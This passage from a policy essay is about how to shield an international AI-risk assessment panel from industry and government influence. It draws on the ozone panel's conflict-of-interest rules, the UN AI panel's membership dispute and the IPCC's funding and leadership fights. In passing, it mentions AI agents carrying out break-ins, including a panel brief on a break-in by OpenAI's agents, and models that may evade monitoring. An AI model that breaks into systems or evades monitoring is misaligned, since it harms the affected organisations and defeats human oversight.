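Predictions about lesser incidents would test the panel's understanding before a catastrophe could. Ord and colleagues recommend this for any risk model that also predicts smaller, more common disasters. Suppose the panel expects between two and eight serious break-ins by AI agents next year, and 25 happen. Its picture of the danger was wrong, and the parties should trust its estimate for larger disasters less until it has explained the error. Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing the experts into two teams that criticise each other's work,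 one estimating the risk as objectively as it can and the other trying to show the danger is real. That might have helped in 1985, when the modellers knew about surface reactions but nobody had the job of asking how bad they could be.

Sometimes the panel's honest estimate of the probability of catastrophe will be a range like 0.01% to 50%, which is too wide to help in choosing a cap. The panel must be free to say so. The parties should decide beforehand what happens in that case, for instance that the existing limit stays in place until the panel can narrow the range. Otherwise each government will read the panel's uncertainty as support for whatever it already wanted to do.

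## Keeping developers from steering the panel

When honest estimates of the risk range from 0.01% to 50%, a panel member who works for an AI developer can argue for the low end, and the head of a safety charity for the high end, without either saying anything false. Members' interests can therefore affect the findings more than they would in seismology, where other people can soon use their own recordings to expose a bad argument.

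### How money can reach an expert

The most visible way a developer can influence the panel is through a member's job or shares. An employee who reports that the company's next model is too dangerous to train may lose a bonus or a career. Shares can influence a member long after the job ends. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, pointed out that an adviser to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and said it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in the company.

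Research funding can influence a whole field. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the European Commission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that AI companies have invested heavily in universities to influence regulators indirectly. In the United States, Congressman Ro Khanna held a roundtable to hear from academics instead of technology executives. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that more than two-thirds of the academics had ties to big technology companies that Khanna had not disclosed. Some of those ties may be trivial, and the count doesn't show that anyone gave biased advice. But a government that turns to universities for an alternative to industry may get less independent advice than it expects.

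Companies and wealthy individuals can also donate to the panel itself. A donor can influence findings without asking for a particular one, because staff who need next year's grant can guess what would annoy the donor. Donors can also influence which topics the panel studies, for example by funding a study of AI in medicine but not one on loss of control.

The prospect of a later job is the hardest form of influence to police, because the developer pays the expert nothing while they are on the panel. A young researcher may hope that a developer will one day offer them several times a university salary.

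### The ozone panel's rules

The Montreal Protocol's technology panel has worked with industry experts for decades and has unusually detailed rules on conflicts of interest. The parties adopted the current version in 2012 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which calls it essential to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. The decision defines a conflict as a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs, or appears to impair, the member's objectivity. An interest that gives a person or organisation an unfair advantage also counts.

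Every member must declare possible conflicts of interest once a year and report any material change within 30 days. The declaration covers patents, shares, research grants, significant advice to governments, and any paid or unpaid job, consultancy or directorship. Members don't have to declare shares in an ordinary mutual fund. They must also say who pays for their work on the panel.

A member may withhold information to protect national security, a court case, a future patent or commercial secrets, but must disclose that they are withholding it and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. This lets employees keep an employer's secrets without letting them hide a conflict of interest while they help write the findings.

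If members disagree about whether a conflict exists, they first try to resolve it through discussion, with an outside mediator if necessary. If that fails, the panel can recuse a member from a defined area of work by a three-fourths majority, with that member not voting. On a panel of 20, this takes 15 of the other 19 members, so five can block the recusal of someone who should step aside. The high threshold also prevents a simple majority from using a supposed conflict to silence an awkward colleague. A partially recused member can join the discussion but not the decision, and even a fully recused member may answer the panel's questions.

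The rules cover pending job applications but exempt strong opinions, jobs a member might someday apply for, and interests that have ended and cannot reasonably affect the member's current judgment.

The secretariat publishes panel members' declarations of interest. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, one of the panel's chairs, Ashley Woodcock, says that he also chairs a charity-owned unit that tests new inhalers with less effect on the climate. The unit has helped pay for his travel and leave for panel work, though he has no part in the commercial side of its trials. Another expert advises trade associations and individual companies on refrigerants. One form still contains the template's prompt to "describe your activity", so nobody seems to check the forms closely. But anyone who doubts a finding about inhalers can look up what Woodcock does.

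### Three candidates for an AI panel

Suppose an AI treaty copied these rules, and its panel included an employee of an AI laboratory, an academic with a company grant and the founder of a safety organisation.

| Candidate | What the rules would catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory employee | Salary, shares, a partner's shares | Loyalty to colleagues, hopes of promotion at a future employer |
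| Academic | Current grants and consultancies, probably a pending grant application | Expired grants, the hope of another one |
| Founder | The directorship, even if unpaid, and research grants | A strong belief that AI is dangerous |

The rule on withheld information would affect the laboratory employee most. If she works on an unreleased model and her contract forbids her to mention it, she must leave the room when the panel discusses whether such models can evade monitoring. The panel may then hold that discussion without the only member who has seen one. This would be a serious loss unless the treaty lets the panel inspect the company's records.

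A panel member who resigned from an AI developer and sold her shares a month before joining would have little to declare, because past interests are exempt unless they could still affect her judgment. But someone who designed a company's safety tests last year could reasonably be thought unable to judge them impartially, so the exemption might not cover her. An AI treaty would do better to bar members from assessing a former employer for a fixed period, such as two years, than to leave colleagues to argue about what is reasonable.

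What the academic must declare depends heavily on dates. He doesn't have to declare in July a grant that ended in June, even if he plans to ask the same company for another in the autumn. Once he applies, he probably has to declare the application, as he would a job application. An AI version of the form should also cover free computing credits and early access to models, which can be worth more to a researcher than cash.

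A founder's roles can each be legitimate but still pose a problem in combination. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. *One Expert, Many Seats*, by the commentator Kahl (2026), describes some of his other connections. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, without competition. The first reason it gave was his position as chair of the International AI Safety Report. He has also joined the board of a British programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but says nobody has shown that anyone checks the roles in combination.

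None of this shows misconduct. An ozone-style declaration would at least list his roles together, so a colleague could see that he shouldn't take part in discussing that programme.

The conflict rule would not count a safety organisation founder's well-known views on AI risk as a conflict, and it shouldn't. An expert who has studied the danger for ten years will probably have formed an opinion about it, and the exemption equally protects members who think the danger is exaggerated. The ozone rules deal with opinions by asking for a balance of perspectives. But a founder's opinion and income are hard to separate, because donors would have less reason to support a safety organisation if the panel found that the risk was small.

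### Confidential review or public declarations

Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers who criticised the UN panel's evidence, compare several other scientific bodies that handle declarations differently. IPCC authors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, which reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.

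Experts may tell a committee in confidence about debts, family shareholdings or salaries that they would never put online, and some would refuse to serve if they had to publish them. But when disclosures are confidential, outsiders must trust the committee. This is easier with the IPCC, whose authors work from published papers that a sceptic can read. An AI panel would rely partly on confidential company records, so readers would be less able to check its conclusions and would have more reason to ask who had reached them.

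An AI treaty panel's work would also be closer to that of the medicines agency. Advice on a medicine often determines whether one company can sell one product, which a climate report rarely does. Advice on whether to allow a particular training run would have a similar effect on a single company. An AI treaty should therefore make the declarations public, perhaps with shareholdings in broad bands instead of exact amounts. It should also set up a standing committee like the IPCC's, because publishing a conflict of interest doesn't reduce the damage unless someone has the power to act on it.

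### The dispute over the UN panel

When Secretary-General António Guterres announced the proposed members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, he promised that they would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The panel says its members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

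Four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, Tony Oweke points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Before joining the council, he negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. According to the panel's member list, the four are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. A wider count of company posts would also include a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing. No member lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

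Four members out of forty can't impose a finding, but they may be able to soften one, particularly in a group that works by broad consensus. Oweke notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Governments widely agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed operating principles, and the resolution that created the panel did not specify how it would get its rules of procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide its conflict-of-interest policy.

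The panel has named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that it had not published the amounts, any conditions or the members' individual declarations. A donor that provides 2% of a budget and one that provides 40% look the same on a list of names. The researchers said explicitly that they had no evidence of capture, and made five demands:

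1. Publish the method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements.
2. Publish records of the panel's deliberations and its responses to experts' comments.
3. Present competing views openly and say how strong the evidence is for each.
4. Publish members' interests and the terms of all donations, and create a standing committee with rules on recusal.
5. Pool donations so that no donor pays for a particular report, and separate the scientific work from the UN office that runs the secretariat.

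The fourth demand would do the most to limit commercial influence, and the fifth would block a form of influence that personal declarations don't cover. Publishing the deliberations is less certain to help, because a company employee who knew that their employer would read the minutes might defend the company more loudly or say nothing. It would be safer to meet privately and publish minority views, as the ozone panel does, because members could still change their minds.

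The critics have connections of their own, which they disclosed. One of them, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Almost anyone who knows enough to assess an AI panel will have some such connection, so a rule excluding everyone who does would leave very few people.

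The dispute intensified on 25 September, when the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation by Nafeez Ahmed. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel has assessed. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. That would be embarrassing for a panel whose members are supposed to be independent of any company. It would not be an admission that any finding was biased, because, at least under the ozone definition, a member can have a conflict even if their judgment is sound.

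The panel's record doesn't suggest that it was protecting OpenAI. Four days before the investigation appeared, the panel published its brief on the break-in by OpenAI's agents and said in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". But one critical brief doesn't rule out influence. A panel may be influenced to avoid certain subjects, and some donors with money in AI companies are also frightened of AI and would welcome a harsh report. The panel could address most of the suspicion by publishing the declarations its members have already had to make.

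### What ozone's industry experts can and can't show

The argument for including industry members is that developers' staff know things nobody else does, such as how models have failed in ways that were never published and which safety measures engineers quietly switch off because they slow down the work. An employee of one company may also notice when a rival's explanation makes no sense. Most people with new AI doctorates go into industry, so a panel that excluded all of them would have a small pool of candidates.

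Engineers on the ozone panel judged whether companies could manage without CFCs, while atmospheric scientists on another panel judged how much damage CFCs did. Supporters can therefore cite the ozone record as good evidence that industry experts can advise on the cost and feasibility of a limit, but it provides little evidence about whether they can judge how dangerous their own employer's product is.

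The companies' incentives were also different, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. A company that lost $100 million in sales to a ban but brought in $80 million from a substitute would be only $20 million worse off, and it could gain overall if its rivals had no substitute to sell. Some of the panel's experts also worked on the alternatives, as Woodcock's unit does, which gave them a mild interest in a faster phase-out. This helped offset the interests of colleagues whose companies wanted more time.

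Under a halt to larger training runs, developers would have no obvious equivalent to the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. They could go on selling their existing models and perhaps smaller specialised ones, but investors have put in money expecting much stronger models, and no permitted product would replace those. A few companies would gain from a halt, such as those that sell monitoring tools or get more out of small models. Their engineers would be worth having on a panel for the same reason as the ozone panel's experts on substitutes, though these companies would have much less money than the ones that stand to lose.

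Developers may sometimes want stricter rules. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, analysts and former government evaluators say that the two companies' warnings appear to be partly an attempt to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. A leading company might welcome a cap just above its newest model, because the cap would keep competitors from overtaking it. It might also push for a measure on which its own models score well. So a panel should be as suspicious of a developer's employee who argues for a strict limit that suits the employer as of one who argues for a lenient limit.

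The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise before the UN panel existed. The initiative's summary, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, describes a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have a separate advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties.

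This is a better arrangement than a ban or ordinary membership, but the number three matters less than what those experts are allowed to do. If a working group needs consensus, one determined member can hold up a finding as easily as three can. A treaty could let industry experts take part fully in work on costs and substitutes. In work on danger, they could explain the evidence, answer questions and point out mistakes, but they would leave before the others agreed on the finding. The ozone rules on recusal already allow something close to this.

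Companies would still have a voice at the UN through the AI for Good Global Commission, which Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs. Its members include the head of Amazon, according to Common Dreams. The International Telecommunication Union, which helps to convene the commission, also provides staff for the scientific panel's secretariat.

A panel will probably have to pay its experts if they are to be free of industry ties. UN panel members receive no salary, according to an official quoted in Citizen Portal's summary of a UN briefing, so their employers in effect pay for their time. A large company can spare a senior researcher for several weeks a year much more easily than a small university can. Full-time salaries would also make it fair to bar members from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave the panel, which would be hard to ask of volunteers.

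### Funders who are worried about AI

Money from people who fear AI can bias a panel as well. An expert paid by a foundation that exists to prevent AI catastrophes has some reason not to conclude that the danger is small. Critics have made this complaint about journalism. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports on the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI and has been attacked over its donors. The centre replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. A panel could say the same, but readers would still want to know who the donors were.

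Safety funders have conflicting interests. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding, $40 billion a year, depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies, according to Stan. A treaty that halted larger training runs could reduce the value of those companies and so cut the budgets of the organisations that had warned about the danger. Researchers who depend on this money might exaggerate the risk to justify their work, or hesitate to recommend the limit that would hurt their funders most.

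These pressures may not cancel out. Every member should declare the original source of their funding, because the money for a charity's grant may have come from a developer's shares. The declaration should also show when several members depend on the same funder, whether a technology company or a foundation that wants to stop one, because their agreement then counts for less.

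## Keeping governments from steering the panel

An expert with no shares, company grant or foundation funding may still owe their seat to a government. Line-by-line approval is the easiest kind of state influence to see, because anyone can compare the draft with the final text. But governments can also influence the work before drafting starts, because they help to choose the experts, set the questions and the deadline, and pay for the work. If they still dislike the result, they can leave.

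### Who gets a seat

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist and chief scientist of the World Bank, had chaired the IPCC since 1996 and said openly that fossil fuels were warming the planet. According to CBS News, the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo in February 2001 asking whether the American government could have Watson replaced immediately. The company also recommended keeping supporters of the previous administration out of decisions at IPCC meetings. The NRDC, an environmental group, later obtained the memo through a freedom-of-information request.

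In April 2002 the Bush administration announced that it would not renominate Robert Watson as chair of the IPCC. He still expected to keep the post, because each country has one vote. On 19 April the IPCC's members elected Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist backed by the United States, by 76 votes to 49.

Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) attributes the American decision to the fossil-fuel industry's advice. NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* adds that the announcement immediately followed closed-door talks with oil, electricity and car lobbyists. The White House denied that ExxonMobil's lobbying played any part in the decision, according to a news report reposted by Global Policy Forum. The public explanation was that developing countries had put forward a very strong candidate and deserved a turn.

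That explanation is partly true. Many developing countries wanted one of their own specialists in the chair, as Dickson (2002) reported, and the United States could not have removed Watson with only its own vote. But the United States also rejected a compromise that would have given developing countries much of what they wanted by having the two men share the post. The memo shows that ExxonMobil wanted Watson gone, but it does not show that the administration dropped him for that reason.

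The change of chair had no obvious effect on the findings. In 2007, under Pachauri, the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the recent warming. A chair has limited control over hundreds of authors. A small AI panel would be easier to influence through appointments, because replacing two or three people could change its majority.

Governments argued about appointments again when they negotiated the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who represented the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that those countries wanted more say in nominating the experts and a channel for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed the channel. The negotiations led to an open call for applications, from which the secretary-general chose 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint.

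Such appointments can pass without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

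The United States objected more to the panel's existence than to its members. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

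The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, which stopped governments from rejecting individual experts they disliked. It also meant Ukraine could not challenge one person's possible conflict of interest without withholding support from the other 39. A treaty could keep the single vote and send complaints about individuals to a conflict-of-interest committee, which would have to apply the same rules to everyone.

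### Which questions, and by when

The resolution that created the UN panel kept military AI off its agenda, and the members cannot overrule that. Governments can also ask the panel to cover particular topics. At the February meeting, China urged it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Many developing countries want the same thing, for good reasons. But the panel's members are part-time volunteers, so if they write more about capacity-building, they will probably write less about something else. A government worried about findings on loss of control could use this limit by requesting many other worthy topics.

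A government can also influence a panel by delaying its reports, without changing the questions it is asked. In the dispute over when the IPCC should finish its three current reports, Antigua and Barbuda proposed completing them all by April 2028, before the technical phase of the global stocktake ends. Saudi Arabia supported a schedule that would deliver the reports on impacts and mitigation in 2029, after the stocktake. According to Bomzan, Saudi Arabia said that the political priorities of "a select group" should not drive the work plan.

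That objection may be sincere, but the later schedule would keep two reports out of the stocktake without any change to their text. The clash was foreseeable, because governments were already discussing the mismatch between the IPCC's cycle of about seven years and the five-year stocktake in 2017. The group they set up to solve it deadlocked.

### Money and staff

The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year, all from voluntary contributions. Its trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, and the panel has been covering the gap from its reserves, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. At the climate talks in Bonn in 2026, an IPCC official said only 19% of that year's approved budget had arrived (PINA).

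The main reason is the United States, which has provided around 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988, or about $67 million, by Carbon Brief's count. That is more than four times as much as the EU, the next-largest direct contributor. The United States gave nothing in 2025. It also cut its contributions in 2017, and other countries made up the difference until it resumed paying.

Governments can also use a budget to get their way in another dispute. The IPCC's next budget had to reflect its expected workload, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin explained, so it depended partly on the disputed timetable. In October 2026 governments agreed on neither the budget nor the timetable. The December agreement released money for 2027, but Carbon Brief has heard that it lets work continue only until the next session. If so, the governments that want a later timetable will still be able to use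 the IPCC's work as leverage in March.

Governments can withdraw staff even more easily. Each IPCC working group has a technical support unit, usually hosted by the co-chairs' home countries. NASA ran the one for the mitigation group. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reports that the US government barred the unit's ten staff from any IPCC work from 14 February 2025. NASA then ended the contract and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, the group's co-chair. No single government could dismiss Calvin as co-chair, a role to which the IPCC's members had elected her, but her own government could eliminate the job that paid her salary.

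### Leaving

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the climate convention, "as soon as possible". His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. It lists the IPCC as a non-UN organisation, which leaves withdrawal from the IPCC undefined.

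The IPCC has no exit procedure, unlike the climate convention, which requires a year's notice. The day after the United States announced its withdrawal, the IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every UN member "with or without a formal announcement" (IPCC). American officials had already stopped attending. They missed the February 2025 session in Hangzhou, the first the United States had missed since the IPCC began. A later administration could presumably return by sending a delegation.

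The US pullback has hurt the panel's scientific work less than its budget. Fifty-five of the current reports' authors work at American institutions, and a group of US universities is raising money for their travel. The US government will have no say in the wording while it stays away. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) notes that the US absence gives European countries and China room to play a larger role.

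An AI panel could not manage so easily, because it would need the records of companies in California. If the United States left, the panel would immediately lose most of its best evidence. A government might therefore gain more by threatening to leave than by leaving, because panel members might soften a finding to keep their access.

### Whether to let governments in

Some people conclude that governments should take part from the start. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, recommend that the UN write its AI reports with "deep involvement from member states", much as the IPCC does. They argue that the negotiation itself is valuable because the officials who take part also work on national policy and in other international talks, and are more likely to use findings they helped to produce.

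The developing countries' case, as Oweke describes it, is similar, but they also wanted a say in who the experts would be. When the Assembly created the panel in August 2025, their spokesman insisted on "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping how the world governs AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Most leading AI researchers work in a few rich countries and China. Even a panel with no link to governments could reflect the priorities of the places where its experts live, and a government without a leading laboratory would have few ways to influence it other than helping to choose those experts.

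The opposing view is that governments given any role will use it to dilute what they don't like. In August the EU said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Pouget and colleagues concede much of this. They expect dilution to be a particular risk when experts assign probabilities to future scenarios, which an AI treaty would need them to do. Their plan therefore also includes a separate, faster report by independent scientists.

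They also considered the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose member governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. They thought this model would work less well for AI because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

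The UN chose something close to the option they warned against. The first half of the warning looks wrong so far, since the panel has written bluntly about loss of control. The second half is harder to judge. The United States voted against the panel, but it also left the IPCC, where it could contest every sentence of the summaries. Taking part did not make that government value the findings. Involvement probably helps most with governments that are undecided or have few experts of their own, and least with a powerful one that has already decided what it wants.

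The panel's independence also meant that governments had not written its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on such rules and publish them. Publication was governments' main way of checking that the rules existed.

### A council that can be outvoted

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to combine the two positions in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. This is the same Oxford proposal that would allow up to three industry experts in each working group. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 governments for three-year terms. The council would approve the central committee of 15 to 20 independent experts, who would write the annual report.

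The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 of its 40 members, voted to change it. Any government on the council that disagreed with the text could add a footnote saying so. This would prevent a single government from holding up the others, as one can at the IPCC. The working groups could also publish their own reports as preliminary drafts without asking the council.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Governments needed to stop a finding |
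|---|---|---|
| UN radiation committee | Its member states | They review drafts but cannot block them |
| IPCC | Elected officers, mostly from governments' nominees | One persistent objector |
| Morse and colleagues' council | The council, from the secretary-general's list | 14 of 40, by refusing to approve the report |
| UN AI panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | They do not review the findings |

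The 14 in the table reflects a weakness in the plan, which also requires the council to approve the finished report, again by two-thirds. Fourteen governments could therefore withhold approval until the experts rewrote a paragraph, even though the governments could not rewrite it themselves. The drafters could fix this by reversing the rule, so that the experts' report stands unless 27 governments reject it.

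The experts' renewable two-year terms are another weakness. The council would approve the list of experts for each term, so an expert who wanted another term would have a reason to avoid displeasing the 14 governments.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

Morse and colleagues' voting rules work because no single government has much influence among 40. In an agreement to limit advanced AI, a single government might have much more. The United States and China would have most of the expertise and companies, and either could block a decision under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

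Governments are a greater danger to the panel when they agree than when they are rivals. Suppose the panel finds that better algorithms have made models at the treaty's cap ten times as dangerous as when the parties signed. If the United States wants to lower the cap and China does not, the Americans will publicise the finding. Their rivalry gives the panel some protection, though its Chinese members may come under pressure to dispute the finding. If both governments want to keep the cap because their armed forces rely on such models, neither has a reason to publicise the finding, and the other parties may never learn of it. The usual safeguards should therefore be judged mainly by how they would work when the two governments agree.

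Fixed terms would have helped Watson, who lost his post when it came up for renewal. Suppose the panel has 18 members who each serve a single six-year term, with three leaving every year. Even if the two governments could choose every replacement, they would need four years to gain a majority. But Calvin's case shows that a secure seat is not enough when a government pays the member's salary. The panel would also have to employ its members and guarantee their pay for the full term.

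Pooled funding would do less than its supporters expect, because the IPCC's trust fund is already pooled and ran short because one country had supplied so much of the money. Compulsory payments can fail too. The United States normally provides about 22% of the core budget of the climate convention's secretariat, and it stopped paying while it was still a party. A reserve is more reliable. If an AI panel cost $30 million a year and the two powers each paid 40%, either could remove $12 million a year by leaving. A reserve of $30 million, collected before the panel started work, would cover that loss for two and a half years. If both powers stopped paying, it would last only 15 months, so the other parties would need to agree in advance to pay more.

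A right to publish without approval matters most when the US and Chinese governments both want a finding withheld. The UN panel already has this right, but it works from public research. A treaty panel would rely on secret records, and a government could call almost any finding a security risk. The treaty should let governments remove only specific kinds of detail, such as the location of a military data centre, within a fixed period of perhaps two weeks. They should not be able to remove the panel's estimate of the danger or its statement that something is missing. The panel should also send its findings to all parties at the same time, so that Washington and Beijing do not see them a few weeks before the others.

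Allowing dissents gives a government that objects to a report an alternative to blocking it. Ireland's representative used this option in the interim International AI Safety Report of 2024, recording a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". The report still came out, and readers could judge its tone for themselves. After the IPCC's failed meeting in October 2026, Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC author, suggested going further and declaring "that most agree and who blocks" (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget*).

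Naming governments that object is a good idea, but naming experts is riskier. If the panel published how each member voted, the Chinese or American government could see which of its own scientists had supported a finding it disliked. Some members might then dissent only to protect their careers at home. The panel could instead publish the dissenting argument and the number of members who supported it, without naming them. Readers would lose some information, as they did when four methyl bromide experts from one country dissented anonymously, so the panel should at least say whether the dissenters came from more than one country.

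None of this obliges either government to act, but a duty to give reasons would make inaction harder to hide. If the panel estimated that the risk at the current cap was above the tolerance in the treaty, each government with a veto would have 30 days to say publicly whether it accepted the estimate and, if it did, why it would not lower the cap. A government could answer with one line about national security, but it would have to either dispute the science, which other experts could check, or admit that it was accepting more risk than it had promised to.

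The duty to publish reasons would be stronger if the treaty automatically lowered the cap for 90 days when a government with a veto missed the deadline. The two powers might refuse to sign that, because an expert finding could then trigger a binding limit. They would have less to fear if the rule applied only when the panel's entire plausible range was above the tolerance, and if either of them could prevent the reduction by publishing its reasons on time.
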